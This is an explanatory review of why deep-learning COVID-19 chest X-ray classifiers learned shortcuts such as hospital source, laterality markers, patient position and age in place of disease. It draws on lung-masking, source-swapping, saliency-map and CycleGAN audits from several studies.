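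They then varied how pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals, keeping each training cohort at 10,000 patients per hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the model did about as well on the Indiana images as on its internal test. When the rates differed about tenfold, internal performance rose, whichever hospital had the higher rate, but performance on the Indiana images did not. The Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its AUCs are imprecise. The rise in internal performance is firmer evidence, since only the distribution of pneumonia between the hospitals had changed.

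### Why a model cannot simply be trained to ignore the source

One remedy is adversarial training, which is meant to remove information about the source from the network's internal features. One part of the network turns the image into features, a second predicts the diagnosis from them, and a third predicts the source from the same features. Training adjusts the features so that the second part predicts accurately and the third does not. Ghimire, Kashyap and colleagues reported in *Learning Invariant Feature Representation to Improve Generalization across Chest X-ray Datasets* (2020) that this improved pneumonia classification on X-rays from a new source.

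If each source supplies only one class, diagnosing the patient and identifying the source are the same task, so no set of features can allow one and prevent the other. If the features have the same distribution in both sources, the model must classify the same fraction q of images as positive in each. It is then wrong about 1 − q of the images in the all-positive source and q of those in the all-negative source. These error rates add up to 1 whatever q is, which is no better than chance. DeGrave and colleagues therefore say that worst-case confounding rules out methods that equalise the features in this way.

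Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a more general limit. For two sources with error rates e₁ and e₂,

e₁ + e₂ ≥ ½ (d_label − d_feature)²

Here d_label measures how much the class proportions differ between the sources, and d_feature measures how much the features differ. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The bound applies when d_label is at least as large as d_feature. With one class per source and identical features, the bound is ½ but the direct calculation gives 1, so the bound is loose in this case. Zhao and colleagues note that it is not always the tightest possible.

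The theorem also applies when the classes are only partly separated by source. The more the class proportions differ between sources, the more accuracy a developer must give up to make the features identical across them. By the same counting argument, the model's error rates on the two sources must then add up to at least the difference in their disease rates. With pneumonia rates like those at Mount Sinai and the NIH, that minimum is 33 percentage points.

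Zhao and colleagues saw signs of this problem when they trained networks to recognise digits in one dataset and adapted them to another with a different mix of digits. Accuracy on the new dataset rose quickly, then slowly declined as training continued, although accuracy on the original one kept improving. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls such methods "fundamentally flawed" when class proportions differ between datasets.

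Matching the features within each class avoids this conflict, because it compares positives from one source only with positives from the other. But it needs positives from both sources, which the pooled COVID-19 datasets did not have. DeGrave and colleagues suggest recording possible confounders and controlling for them. For example, a developer who knows the projection of every image can compare AP positives with AP negatives, if both classes include AP images. This controls for projection, but not for unrecorded differences in texture or processing.

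## What happened when the lungs were blacked out or the sources were exchanged?

If a network can still pick out the COVID-19 images after researchers black out the lungs, it must be using something else in the picture. Several groups ran such tests in 2020 and 2021. The tests are limited because a network that never sees lungs has to use the background, while one trained on whole X-rays might still use the lungs. Dhont and colleagues left the images whole and exchanged the sources, taking the test positives from the hospitals that had supplied the training negatives.

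### Covering the lungs

Gianluca Maguolo and Loris Nanni believed they were the first to address this problem for COVID-19 X-rays. In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, they took images from Cohen's collection (which then held 144 frontal X-rays), the NIH archive, CheXpert and Kermany's X-rays of children. They resized each image so that its shorter side was 360 pixels, then hid most of the lungs by placing a black square up to 300 pixels wide over the centre. They trained AlexNet to identify which of the four collections each image came from, using only the remaining border.

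Cohen's images were divided into eleven parts, and the network was trained on ten and tested on the other, with each part serving as the test set in turn. As far as the records allowed, all the images from one contributing doctor were kept in the same part, so that the network could not succeed by recognising a particular hospital or X-ray machine.

With the largest square, the AUC was 0.928 for telling Cohen's images from NIH images, 0.987 for Cohen's against CheXpert and 0.993 for Cohen's against Kermany's. The other three pairs all reached 0.999. In another version, Maguolo and Nanni equalised the contrast and cropped the images to similar proportions, in case the network was relying on contrast or proportions, but no pair fell below 0.921. Their preprint gives the range as 0.921 to 0.999, and Roberts and colleagues quote it as 0.9210 to 0.9997. All these figures measure how well the network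 recognised the source of an image, not how well it diagnosed disease.

An AUC measures how well the network ranks images. When the network had to choose a source for each image, it assigned only 88 of the 144 images in Cohen's collection correctly, though it rarely mistook an image from elsewhere for one of Cohen's. Maguolo and Nanni suggest that the collection has no distinctive look because doctors all over the world contributed to it. Even so, a model trained on a pooled dataset could separate the classes by recognising only the source of the negatives.

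Roberts and colleagues also report that the network could "diagnose" (their quotation marks) COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.68 in another experiment with the lungs covered. AlexNet was trained to separate Cohen's images from two of the other collections, then tested on the remaining Cohen images and the collection it had not seen. The AUC was 0.68 when the unseen collection was the NIH archive and 0.62 when it was CheXpert. The figure measures how well the network recognized image sources when the negatives came from a new collection, not how well it detected disease.

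When Kermany's images were the unseen collection, the AUC was 0.36 or 0.42, depending on how the researchers had divided Cohen's images, so the network tended to give the children's X-rays higher COVID-19 scores than the COVID-19 X-rays. Maguolo and Nanni's explanation is that it had learned what NIH and CheXpert images look like, and that Kermany's resemble them even less than Cohen's do.

The black square also hid some evidence of the source, since an image's contrast and texture extend across the lungs. Maguolo and Nanni therefore regard their results as a lower bound on what a network could achieve with the whole image.

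### Background patches and missing lungs

Networks can classify images better than chance from much less than a border. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes experiments in which Dhar and Shamir (2021) cut a patch of 20 by 20 pixels from the background of every image in a dataset and trained networks on the patches alone. The patches looked blank, but on Yale Faces B, a set of portraits, the networks identified the right person about 88% of the time, compared with less than 4% for guessing. On Kvasir, a set of endoscopy images, they identified the right category 31% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The COVID-19 images that Dhar and Shamir tested were CT scans, so their work supports the general point about backgrounds but gives no figure for chest X-rays.

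Some images have no blank patch of background because the body fills the frame. Erukude and colleagues propose applying mathematical filters to the whole image, which alter the visible content and the background noise differently. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) also develops ways to detect the bias without isolating background.

*Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening*, by Sadre, Sundaram and colleagues (2021), reports the most thorough test of this kind on X-rays. They used the COVIDx dataset with its three diagnostic labels: normal, other pneumonia and COVID-19. A separate network outlined the lungs, and the team used the outlines to make four altered copies of the dataset. Two copies kept only the lungs, cut out either along their outline or as rectangles around them. The other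 two removed the lungs in the same two ways. Removing a rectangle matters because a lung-shaped hole still shows the lung's shape.

The team trained five networks on each version: two releases of COVID-Net, AlexNet, VGG-11 and ResNet-50. The table gives the range across the five.

| Version of the images | Accuracy | Sensitivity for COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.0–93.3% | 87–93% |
| Lungs only, along the outline | 88.7–92.0% | 88–91% |
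| Lungs only, in rectangles | 89.7–92.0% | 89–94% |
| Lungs removed along the outline | 87.3–92.7% | 85–94% |
| Lungs removed in rectangles | 81.7–89.7% | 85–92% |

Even the harshest removal left the sensitivity for COVID-19 almost unchanged, and in both releases of COVID-Net it rose slightly. Most of the lost accuracy came from the other two classes, normal X-rays and other pneumonias. AlexNet's sensitivity for other pneumonias, for example, dropped from 89% to 76%. This would be expected if the networks needed the lungs to tell normal X-rays from other pneumonias, which come from the same source in COVIDx, but not to recognise COVID-19 images, which come from different sources.

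Still, 76% is well above the 33% expected from guessing among three classes. Normal and pneumonia images remained fairly easy to tell apart without lungs, and their source can't explain that. Something outside the lungs must also be related to illness, perhaps the projection or the equipment attached to a sick patient. So high scores without lungs don't by themselves prove that a network recognised the source.

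Sadre and colleagues also made heat maps of ResNet-50's decisions. The maps usually highlighted the lungs when the images contained them, and areas such as the stomach and arms when the lungs were missing. Accuracy stayed high even without the lungs, so a map centred on the lungs doesn't show that the network needed them.

### Exchanging the sources

Dhont and colleagues tested five networks. They trained four standard designs, VGG19, ResNet50, InceptionV3 and DenseNet201, on each of four datasets. They used the fifth, COVID-Net, as its developers had released it in March 2021, already trained.

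The X-rays in their BIMCV dataset all came from one databank and were taken at 11 medical centres in the Valencia region between 26 February and 18 April 2020. The team used only images with an RT-PCR result from the same day. The negatives included normal X-rays and other pneumonias. The second dataset was COVIDxB8, whose negatives came from RSNA and whose positives came from elsewhere. The team then exchanged classes to make two more datasets, one with BIMCV positives and COVIDxB8 negatives, and the other with COVIDxB8 positives and BIMCV negatives. Each test set held 300 positive and 300 negative images. All images went through the same resizing and contrast equalisation.

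On the internal test for COVIDxB8, the five networks had a precision of at least 0.96 and a recall of 0.77 to 0.87. On BIMCV, their precision was 0.55 to 0.61 and their recall was 0.41 to 0.55. Because the two classes were equal in size, the false alarm rate can be calculated from these figures. COVID-Net flagged 41% of the infected patients in BIMCV and about 34% of the uninfected ones. The five networks' overall accuracy on BIMCV works out to 54% to 59%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

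A fall like this has several possible causes. A network that relied on the source would fail on BIMCV, because both classes there come from the same databank. A network that had learned real signs of severe COVID-19 from published cases might also fail, if the Valencian patients were less ill. A network could also fail because the new images looked different from those it was trained on. In all three cases, its answers would no longer correlate with the diagnosis, and its accuracy would fall towards 50%.

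Dhont's team trained networks on COVIDx positives and BIMCV negatives. On internal tests, the networks had a recall of 0.84 to 0.94 and a precision of at least 0.98. When the team exchanged the sources and tested the same networks on BIMCV positives and COVIDx negatives, recall fell to between 0.04 and 0.08.

After the exchange, the networks did worse than chance. Their precision was only 0.10 to 0.32, so they flagged uninfected patients more often than infected ones. Low recall alone would not show this, because a network that flagged 4% of all patients at random would also find only 4% of the infected ones, but half of the patients it flagged would be infected in a balanced test set. The next table gives the share of images that each network misclassified after the exchange. The figures for negatives are approximate because they are calculated from the rounded precision and recall that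 were published.

| Network | Trained on COVIDx positives and BIMCV negatives: errors on BIMCV positives | Errors on COVIDx negatives | Trained on BIMCV positives and COVIDx negatives: errors on BIMCV negatives | Errors on COVIDx positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 95% | 45% | 98% | 58% |
| ResNet50 | 92% | 17% | 95% | 42% |
| InceptionV3 | 96% | 21% | 98% | 35% |
| DenseNet201 | 96% | 27% | 100% | 20% |

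A score below chance is stronger evidence of source recognition than a fall to chance. VGG19 was right for about 30% of the images in the first pairing, so reversing all its answers would have made it right for 70%. Its answers must therefore have contained some information about the diagnosis. Unfamiliar images or undetectable disease would have reduced its accuracy to about chance, not below it. Reliance on opacity would not have reversed its answers either, as long as opacity is more common in infected patients than in uninfected ones in both pairings. Dhont's team had reversed the relation between source and diagnosis, and the networks' answers reversed with it.

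### The direction that looked milder

Networks trained on BIMCV positives and COVIDx negatives had a recall of 0.42 to 0.80 when tested on COVIDx positives and BIMCV negatives, with DenseNet201 the highest. Recall was only 0.04 to 0.08 when the training and test pairings were swapped. But the networks with the higher recall had a precision of only 0.30 to 0.44, and the table shows that they classified nearly every uninfected patient from BIMCV as infected. Their overall accuracy works out at 22% to 40%, which is worse than the 30% to 46% in the direction with the lower recall.

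The difference in recall probably arises because COVIDxB8 is not a single source, so only BIMCV switched between the positive and negative classes. A network trained on BIMCV positives and RSNA negatives was not trained on any images from the repositories that supplied the COVIDx positives. It had to classify those images by which of its two training sources they resembled more, and the four networks did this differently.

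The errors on BIMCV images are the clearest result of the experiment. When BIMCV had supplied the negatives in training, the networks classified 92% to 96% of its infected patients as negative. When it had supplied the positives, they classified 95% to 100% of its uninfected patients as positive. In both cases, the networks gave nearly all BIMCV images the label that BIMCV images had carried in training, regardless of the patient's test result.

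Dhont's team left COVID-Net out of the exchange because they had only the trained version. They also warn that their networks and datasets may not represent all others. Still, four quite different networks behaved alike on the BIMCV images, so the result is hard to attribute to one network's design.

### Tests on sources the network had never seen

In *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021), Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues questioned the AUC of 0.95 that their group had reported in 2020 on a small dataset that drew on Cohen's collection. They had later judged those images to be of questionable use.

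The new study used better-documented images. The COVID-19 cases came from BIMCV, a hospital in Arkansas and Hannover Medical School. The other pneumonia cases came from the NIH archive, CheXpert and PadChest, all from before the pandemic. The researchers avoided Kermany's X-rays of children and cropped each image to a rectangle around the lungs, which removed most of the letters and markers near the corners. A ResNet50 trained on a mixture of the sources reached an AUC of 0.997 on held-out images. The researchers thought this was suspiciously high because radiologists find the task difficult.

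They then trained the network on one source per class and tested it on sources that had supplied no training images.

| Training sources (COVID-19 / other pneumonia) | AUC on held-out images from the same sources | AUC on unseen sources |
|---|---|---|
| Hannover / NIH | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| BIMCV / PadChest | 0.96 | 0.63 |

The perfect score in the first row rests on only 30 images, but the test on unseen sources used more than 900. The result was again worse than chance, even though nobody had deliberately exchanged the sources in that test. The network classified only 12% of the CheXpert pneumonias correctly and labelled the rest COVID-19. Presumably the CheXpert images looked more like those from Hannover than those from the NIH, much as Kermany's images had resembled AlexNet's training images less than Cohen's had. The score on an external test can therefore be well below 0.5 or somewhat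 above it, depending on which new sources the researchers choose.

Both sources in the second row come from the Valencia region, and the same team processed them the same way. Ben Ahmed and colleagues hoped this would leave the network little to learn except the disease. The smaller gap suggests matching the sources helped, but it did not prevent the failure. The researchers think the network may have learned some real signs of COVID-19, because 0.63 is better than chance.

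That is possible, but the test can't establish it. Each of the unseen sources also supplied only one class, so a shortcut that several hospitals share could raise the score too. The network trained on BIMCV correctly classified 88% of the Arkansas cases, while the one trained on Hannover images classified 68%, and Ben Ahmed and colleagues suggest that some confounders carry over from one source to another.

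Ben Ahmed and colleagues also tried to repair the network trained on Hannover and NIH images by continuing its training on 80 new COVID-19 images from BIMCV and 80 new pneumonia images from CheXpert. Accuracy rose from 51% to 98% on BIMCV and from 12% to 94% on CheXpert. The team hypothesised that the extra training helped the network to ignore the marks of the source. However, the new images again came from one source per class, so the network may simply have learned to recognise two more sources. Heat maps did not show which explanation was right, and the team concluded only that a model can be adapted to work locally.

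### Could differences between the patients explain it?

The patients differed between sources. Roberts and colleagues expect published cases, which supplied many of the COVIDx positives, to be more severe, and Dhont's team acknowledge that BIMCV probably contains mild cases with no visible changes in the lungs. Maguolo and Nanni summarise a Spanish study by Tabik and colleagues in which accuracy was 97% for severe cases and 66% for mild ones. Milder disease could therefore partly explain why networks trained on COVIDxB8 had poor recall on BIMCV.

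Disease severity could even explain a below-chance score in one direction of the exchange. A network trained on COVIDx positives and BIMCV negatives might have learned to flag very sick lungs. It would then miss mildly ill patients from Valencia and flag some of the RSNA patients with other pneumonias. The low recall of 0.04 to 0.08 does not rule this out.

The other direction is much harder to explain this way. A network that flagged very sick lungs should have flagged more of the COVIDx positives than of the BIMCV negatives, many of whom had no pneumonia, but all four networks did the opposite. A rule that flagged healthy-looking lungs would explain those errors, but not the networks' recall of 0.98 or higher on the internal test, where they had to separate Valencian COVID-19 patients from RSNA images that included many normal X-rays.

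A comparison using the same infected patients is more telling. When Dhont's team trained and tested networks on BIMCV alone, the networks detected 59% to 71% of the 300 COVID-19 patients in the test set. When RSNA images replaced the BIMCV negatives in training, the same designs detected 98% to 100% of those 300 patients, with few false alarms among the RSNA images. Both sets of negatives contained normal X-rays and other pneumonias, so there is no obvious medical reason why the RSNA set should have been so much easier to tell from COVID-19.

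Where a patient had several X-rays, Ben Ahmed and colleagues chose one from the most severe stage of the illness with a positive RT-PCR. Even so, their network trained on Hannover and NIH images recognised only about half of the BIMCV cases.

None of these comparisons can rule out every difference between the populations. If Valencian patients were older than NIH patients, or more often lay down for the X-ray, a network could have recognised the source from their age or position, which would still be a shortcut. The exchange shows that the networks' answers followed the source, but not which property allowed them to recognise it. It was probably not just the printed markers, because Dhont's team found the same failure after blacking out everything except the lungs.

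Severity and source can also be correlated within a single hospital. Ben Ahmed and colleagues give the example of a COVID-19 ward with its own X-ray machine. If the machine leaves a recognisable signature on its images, a network could learn to diagnose COVID-19 from that signature.

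## What did the models look at instead of the lungs?

The models relied partly on laterality tokens (the left/right markers on X-rays), arrows and other annotations, the edges of the image and the position of the patient's shoulders. They probably used some real signs of disease as well. The main evidence is an audit by DeGrave and colleagues at the University of Washington, posted as a preprint in autumn 2020 and published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. The team measured how far performance fell on X-rays from new hospitals, then used saliency maps, artificially altered X-rays and manual edits to identify the features that influenced the models.

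The team trained its own networks to audit, because research groups usually published instructions for making a model instead of the trained model. Training involves chance, so the same instructions can produce different networks. The team therefore designed one network typical of the published ones and varied it slightly. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, a news article on the journal version, reports that the team audited hundreds of networks. Most of the preprint's figures are averages over five training runs of DenseNet-121.

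### Two datasets and a large drop

Dataset I was modeled on the usual training data of 2020. It combined 408 X-rays from Cohen's GitHub collection, of which 312 showed COVID-19, with 112,120 from ChestX-ray14. Dataset II combined 1,596 COVID-19 X-rays from BIMCV-COVID-19+ with 96,270 X-rays from PadChest. It was supposed to be fairer, because both collections came from the Valencia region and the same research team had published them. However, PadChest came from one hospital and BIMCV-COVID-19+ from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

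The team trained networks on each dataset and tested them on held-out images from both. The last column gives the drop in AUC as a share of the AUC above 0.5.

| Training data | Internal AUC | External AUC | Above-chance AUC lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 | 47% |
| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 | 60% |

DeGrave and colleagues describe the first of these losses as half of the model's performance. The university's computer science school, the Allen School (2021), reported it as accuracy falling by half, which would mean a drop from about 99% to 50%, no better than guessing. The model's external AUC of 0.76 is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

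Networks trained on the single-region dataset lost at least as much performance on external images as the others, although the team had expected that dataset to offer fewer shortcuts. The gap between 0.76 and 0.70 is only weak evidence that Dataset II was worse, because the standard deviations between training runs were 0.04 and 0.05 and the two groups of networks were tested on different external images. Ben Ahmed and colleagues later found a similar drop with the same two Spanish collections, even after cropping the images to the lungs.

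### Other explanations for the drop

A network could do badly on new images without having learned a shortcut, so DeGrave's team tested several other explanations. One was that DenseNet-121 was too complex, since an earlier study had linked more complex networks to learning misleading correlations. But the simpler models they tried did not narrow the gap. The team suggest that their result differs because the earlier study gave some training examples extra weight, which they did not do.

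They also tested whether predicting 14 other chest findings along with COVID-19 mattered, but networks with a single output for COVID-19 had the same problem. Across all these variants and both datasets, the external AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.74.

The third possibility was that "positive" meant different things in the two datasets. Most of the GitHub images came from publications, so they were likely to show visible disease. In BIMCV-COVID-19+, a positive label meant a positive laboratory test, even if the lungs looked normal. The team relabelled the BIMCV images so that an X-ray counted as positive only if a radiologist had also noted definite or possible signs of COVID-19. If the labels had caused the drop, networks trained on Dataset II should have done much better on Dataset I after this change. Their external AUC rose only from 0.70 to 0.74, a gain smaller than the standard deviation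 between runs, and their internal AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.973.

DeGrave and colleagues concluded that shortcuts were the best remaining explanation, but image quality could also have contributed. A network that had learned to recognise haze in clean hospital files might miss it in a compressed picture from a journal. The AUCs alone can't rule this out, so the case for shortcuts depends on the tests of individual features.

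### Saliency maps

To make saliency maps, the team used a method called Expected Gradients. It compares an X-ray x with many background images x′, here COVID-negative images from the training data, and gives each pixel i a score:

φᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ]

Here f is the network's output and E is the average over randomly chosen background images and values of α between 0 and 1. The calculation has four steps:

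1. Pick a background image and a value of α at random.
2. Blend the two images. At α = 0 the blend is the background image, and at α = 1 it is the X-ray being explained.
3. Calculate how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in pixel i of the blend, and multiply this by the difference in brightness between the two images at that pixel.
4. Repeat with other background images and blends, and average the results.

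Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.9 in the X-ray and 0.1 in the background image, and the output rises by 2 per unit of brightness throughout the blend. The pixel's score for that background image is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If its brightness were the same in both images, the score would be zero. The scores of all the pixels add up to the output for the X-ray minus the average output for the background images.

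The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also frequently highlighted laterality tokens, whose style differed between the positive and negative collections, as well as arrows and other annotations found only in the GitHub images. In one COVID-19 image, the map was brightest in the bottom corners, outside the lungs. In another, only the diaphragm stood out. Other maps highlighted the image edges and the outline of the heart.

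DeGrave and colleagues attribute the highlights on the edges, heart and diaphragm to differences in projection and in how patients stood, since radiologists don't routinely look there for COVID-19. This explanation is more convincing for the edges than for the diaphragm, because COVID-19 often affects the lowest parts of the lungs and a highlight along the diaphragm could partly reflect disease.

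### Are the maps reliable?

Other researchers had found that saliency maps for medical networks often failed to mark the diseased area, and they questioned whether such maps were trustworthy. DeGrave's team replied that either the maps were inaccurate, or they were accurate and the network didn't use the diseased area.

To find out whether the highlighted pixels mattered, they took 100 images that the network had classified as negative. In each, they replaced the 10% of pixels with the largest scores, positive or negative, with the corresponding pixels from an average COVID-19 X-ray. As a control, they replaced the same number of pixels at random. Both changes should make the image look more positive to the network, but replacing the highlighted pixels raised the log odds significantly more. (The preprint's supplementary text describes a shift in the negative direction. Its own figure shows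 the opposite, so this looks like a slip.)

To check whether the choice of background images mattered, the team also replaced the negatives from one dataset with negatives from the other. The maps for several X-rays hardly changed.

These checks support using the maps to find pixels that affect the output, but they don't show what the network detected there. In the lungs, it could be haze or only the texture of a hospital's files. The maps are therefore better at revealing a shortcut outside the lungs than at showing that a network has none. Janizek also told the Allen School that a network may appear to behave well on a few X-rays, and that the problems become clear only after looking at many.

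### Turning negative X-rays into positive ones

The team's second method was a CycleGAN, a set of networks that learns to convert one kind of image into another. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network makes images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. CycleGAN doesn't need pairs of X-rays showing the same person with and without COVID-19, which the collections lacked.

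It has two generators. G turns a COVID-negative X-ray X into a positive-looking one, and F turns a positive X-ray Y into a negative-looking one. A discriminator D_Y estimates the probability that an image is a real positive, and D_X does the same for negatives. The adversarial loss for G is

L_GAN(G, D_Y) = E[log D_Y(Y)] + E[log(1 − D_Y(G(X)))]

The first term is highest when the discriminator classifies real positives as real, and the second when it classifies artificial ones as artificial. Training adjusts D_Y to raise this value and G to lower it, so G has to make images that D_Y can't distinguish from real positives. The loss for F and D_X has the same form, with X and Y exchanged.

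This alone would let G ignore its input and produce some other patient's positive X-ray. A second loss discourages that by requiring each image to survive a round trip through both generators:

L_cyc = E‖F(G(X)) − X‖₁ + E‖G(F(Y)) − Y‖₁

The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. The total loss adds this sum to the two adversarial losses. After about a week of training on each dataset, the team could compare an X-ray with its converted version to see what had changed.

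The generators increased or reduced the opacity of both lungs, much as a radiologist would expect, so the collections did contain a visible sign of disease that a network could learn. But the generators also frequently added or removed left/right markers and annotations, and changed the brightness along the image borders.

A CycleGAN can learn differences between two collections that a diagnostic network doesn't use. So the team ran the diagnostic networks on the converted images and calculated the AUC with the original labels. The AUC fell from above 0.99 to 0.14 for one dataset and 0.11 for the other. The networks now usually ranked the converted negatives above the converted positives, so the generators had changed most of what the networks relied on.

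The result doesn't show how much of the reversal was due to the tokens and how much to the lungs, because the generators changed both at once. They may also have altered fine texture in ways nobody would notice when comparing the images.

### Exchanging tokens and moving shoulders

To test individual features, the team edited X-rays by hand. They swapped the patches containing the laterality tokens between one positive and one negative image and recorded how the output changed. The shoulders in COVID-19 images tended to reach the upper edge, so in a separate test the team copied the shoulders and collarbones of a negative image to its top corners. They later repeated this with another X-ray.

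Cutting and pasting alone can change a network's output, for instance by creating sharp edges. As a control, the team repeated each edit 1,000 times with randomly chosen patches of the same size. They calculated an empirical p-value as (r + 1)/1,001, where r is the number of random patches that changed the output more than the real edit did. The last column of the table gives r, worked out from the published p-values.

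| Edit | Log odds of COVID-19 | Probability of COVID-19 | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative image given the positive image's token | −13.86 to −0.01 | 0.0001% to 49.8% | 4 |
| Positive image given the negative image's token | 10.00 to 4.37 | 99.995% to 98.8% | 0 |
| Shoulders moved to the top corners | −11.24 to −4.77 | 0.001% to 0.8% | 4 |
| Shoulders moved, second X-ray | −8.75 to −3.33 | 0.02% to 3.5% | 6 |

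The token multiplied the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 in the negative image by about a million, from one in a million to nearly even, though nothing in the patient's lungs had changed. In the positive image, the exchange cut the odds by a factor of about 280, but the predicted probability of COVID-19 stayed close to 1. Something else in that image pointed strongly to COVID-19, and the test can't show whether it was a sign of disease or another shortcut.

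None of these edits moved an image's score across the 50% threshold, although the first came very close. But fewer than 2% of the images in either dataset were positive, so a developer who wanted to catch most cases might well choose a lower threshold, and edits like these could then change the result.

The team also swapped two tokens that the saliency maps had not highlighted. The log odds changed by only 0.01 in one image and 0.09 in the other, no more than would be expected from swapping random patches. At least in these examples, the saliency maps therefore showed which tokens mattered, and the networks did not depend on every token.

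The p-values are for individual X-rays that the team chose. They are good evidence that a token or the shoulders can strongly influence a network's prediction, but they don't measure the average effect or the share of patients whose diagnosis would change.

### Tokens and text in other studies

A network can easily read the left or right marker on a radiograph. *Effectiveness of Deep Learning Algorithms to Determine Laterality in Radiographs* describes a network that distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.999. It also correctly classified two images that people had set aside because the markers were too incomplete to read.

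Text in at least some COVIDx images revealed the class. *Data Augmentation using Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs) for GAN-based Detection of Pneumonia* (2020) shows sample COVID-19 images with annotations at the top left and pneumonia images with an R on the left side. It describes these marks as consistent within each class but doesn't count them.

Text on an X-ray can also reveal the projection. Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025), in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, trained networks to distinguish AP from PA images. A network trained on the original X-rays became significantly less accurate when the researchers removed the text from the test images, which showed that it relied partly on the text. Networks trained on images without text did well whether or not the test images contained it, so the anatomy alone was enough to identify the projection.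 In a COVID-19 dataset, a model could use the text to infer the projection and then use the projection to predict the diagnosis.

Annotations are common enough for this to matter. When Selby and colleagues tested their software for removing them, only 8.9% of the X-rays had none. The software cleared 88.5% of all the images completely and left some or all of the text in most of the rest. In about 0.5%, it misidentified jewellery or metal on clothing as an annotation and painted over part of the lungs.

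Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, looked for the part of a network that responds to text. They examined a vision transformer trained on ordinary photographs. It has 144 attention heads, small components that determine which patches of an image influence one another. In 123 of 200 images from Cohen's collection (62%), one head gave the top left corner, where text often appears, more than twice as much attention as the centre of the image. When the researchers replaced that corner with a plausible background, the head's attention to the lungs rose by an average factor of 1.52 in those 123 images and hardly changed in the others.

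They then disabled the head in a version of the network trained to sort chest X-rays into five classes, four for findings other than COVID-19 and one for no finding. The prediction changed for only 10 of the 200 images, at about the same rate whether or not the head had focused on the corner. Disabling two more heads along with it changed 20 predictions, again at a similar rate in both groups.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network also carry the information from the text, so removing a few heads can't reveal a hidden dependence on it. That is possible, but they would have gotten the same result if the classifier didn't use the text at all. The token exchange tests this more directly, because it changes the text and measures the effect on the diagnosis.

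### Why an external test can miss a shortcut

An external test won't expose a shortcut if the same misleading feature also accompanies COVID-19 in the new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues give the patient's sex as an example. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both the original and the new hospitals, a network that recognised men would rank patients better than chance in both, without detecting any disease.

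Networks trained on one dataset to predict a patient's sex or the X-ray projection had an AUC of at least 0.949 on the other dataset, which confirmed that networks could recognise such features in images from new hospitals.

Sex can't have helped the models much in these two datasets. In each, the share of women was 7.7 percentage points lower in the COVID-19 collection than in the negative one, so predicting from sex alone would give an AUC of only 0.54. The association between projection and COVID-19 reversed between the datasets. In Dataset II, 58% of the BIMCV images but only 5% of the PadChest images were anteroposterior (AP). In Dataset I, 26% of the GitHub images were AP, compared with 40% of the negatives. A network that had learned from Dataset II to associate AP with COVID-19 would have done worse on Dataset I because of it.

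Patient position is a better candidate. The team averaged all the images in each of the four collections, which left visible only what stays in the same place from patient to patient. The averages showed differences in the tokens and along the image borders. DeGrave and colleagues report that the difference in position between positives and negatives appeared in both datasets, so it could have raised the external scores. They didn't measure by how much.

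They nevertheless concluded that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. They attributed half of it to shortcuts that failed in new hospitals, and some of the rest to shortcuts that still worked there. This estimate assumes that shortcuts caused the whole drop in performance at the new hospitals. If poor image quality caused part of the drop, real signs of disease could account for a larger share.

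The team therefore recommended examining which features a network uses, as well as testing it on images from new hospitals. They also told Physics World that every hospital contributing to a dataset should supply both positive and negative images. DeGrave thought doctors were probably not using many of these models to treat patients, since they normally relied on PCR. But he told the Allen School that several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, and that it was unclear whether they used it for patient care or only for research.

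## Could age, posture or image contrast give the answer away?

All three could, because a network can detect each of them in an X-ray with no text on it. The evidence that COVID-19 models used them is uneven. Researchers measured a difference in contrast and sharpness between the positive and negative images in COVIDx, the dataset used to train COVID-Net. The case for age rests mostly on a strong inference from how compilers built the datasets. The best-known story about posture comes from a magazine article that gives no source for it.

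### Adults against toddlers

In datasets that took their controls from Kermany's X-rays, the COVID-19 patients were adults and the controls were children between one and five years old. A small child's rib cage differs from an adult's in size and shape, and the bones are still growing. Developers usually resize every image to the same dimensions, which hides some of the difference in size but not in proportions. A model could therefore classify nearly every image correctly by labelling all adults as having COVID-19. In a hospital that treats only adults, that rule would flag every patient, giving a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

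Many studies took this risk. In their preprint, Roberts and colleagues counted 16 papers with Kermany controls out of 61. The published review covered 62 papers, according to Healthcare in Europe, so the final count may differ slightly. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) lists 12 papers whose normal or pneumonia images showed children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients averaged over 40.

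Neither team tested whether those models relied on age. Roberts and colleagues wrote that such a model was likely to score too well because it was only separating children from adults. Ben Ahmed and colleagues argued that these models had probably learned lung size, because networks can learn the size of an object. In July 2021, MIT Technology Review's *Hundreds of AI tools have been built to catch covid* reported as fact that the models had learned to identify children instead of COVID-19.

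A direct test would train the same network twice on the same COVID-19 images, once with children as controls and once with adults, and compare the two versions on adult patients. Ideally, both groups of controls would come from one hospital, because swapping Kermany's images for the NIH archive changes the country, equipment and file processing as well as the age, and any of these could cause a difference in performance. No published COVID-19 experiment appears to have changed only the controls' age.

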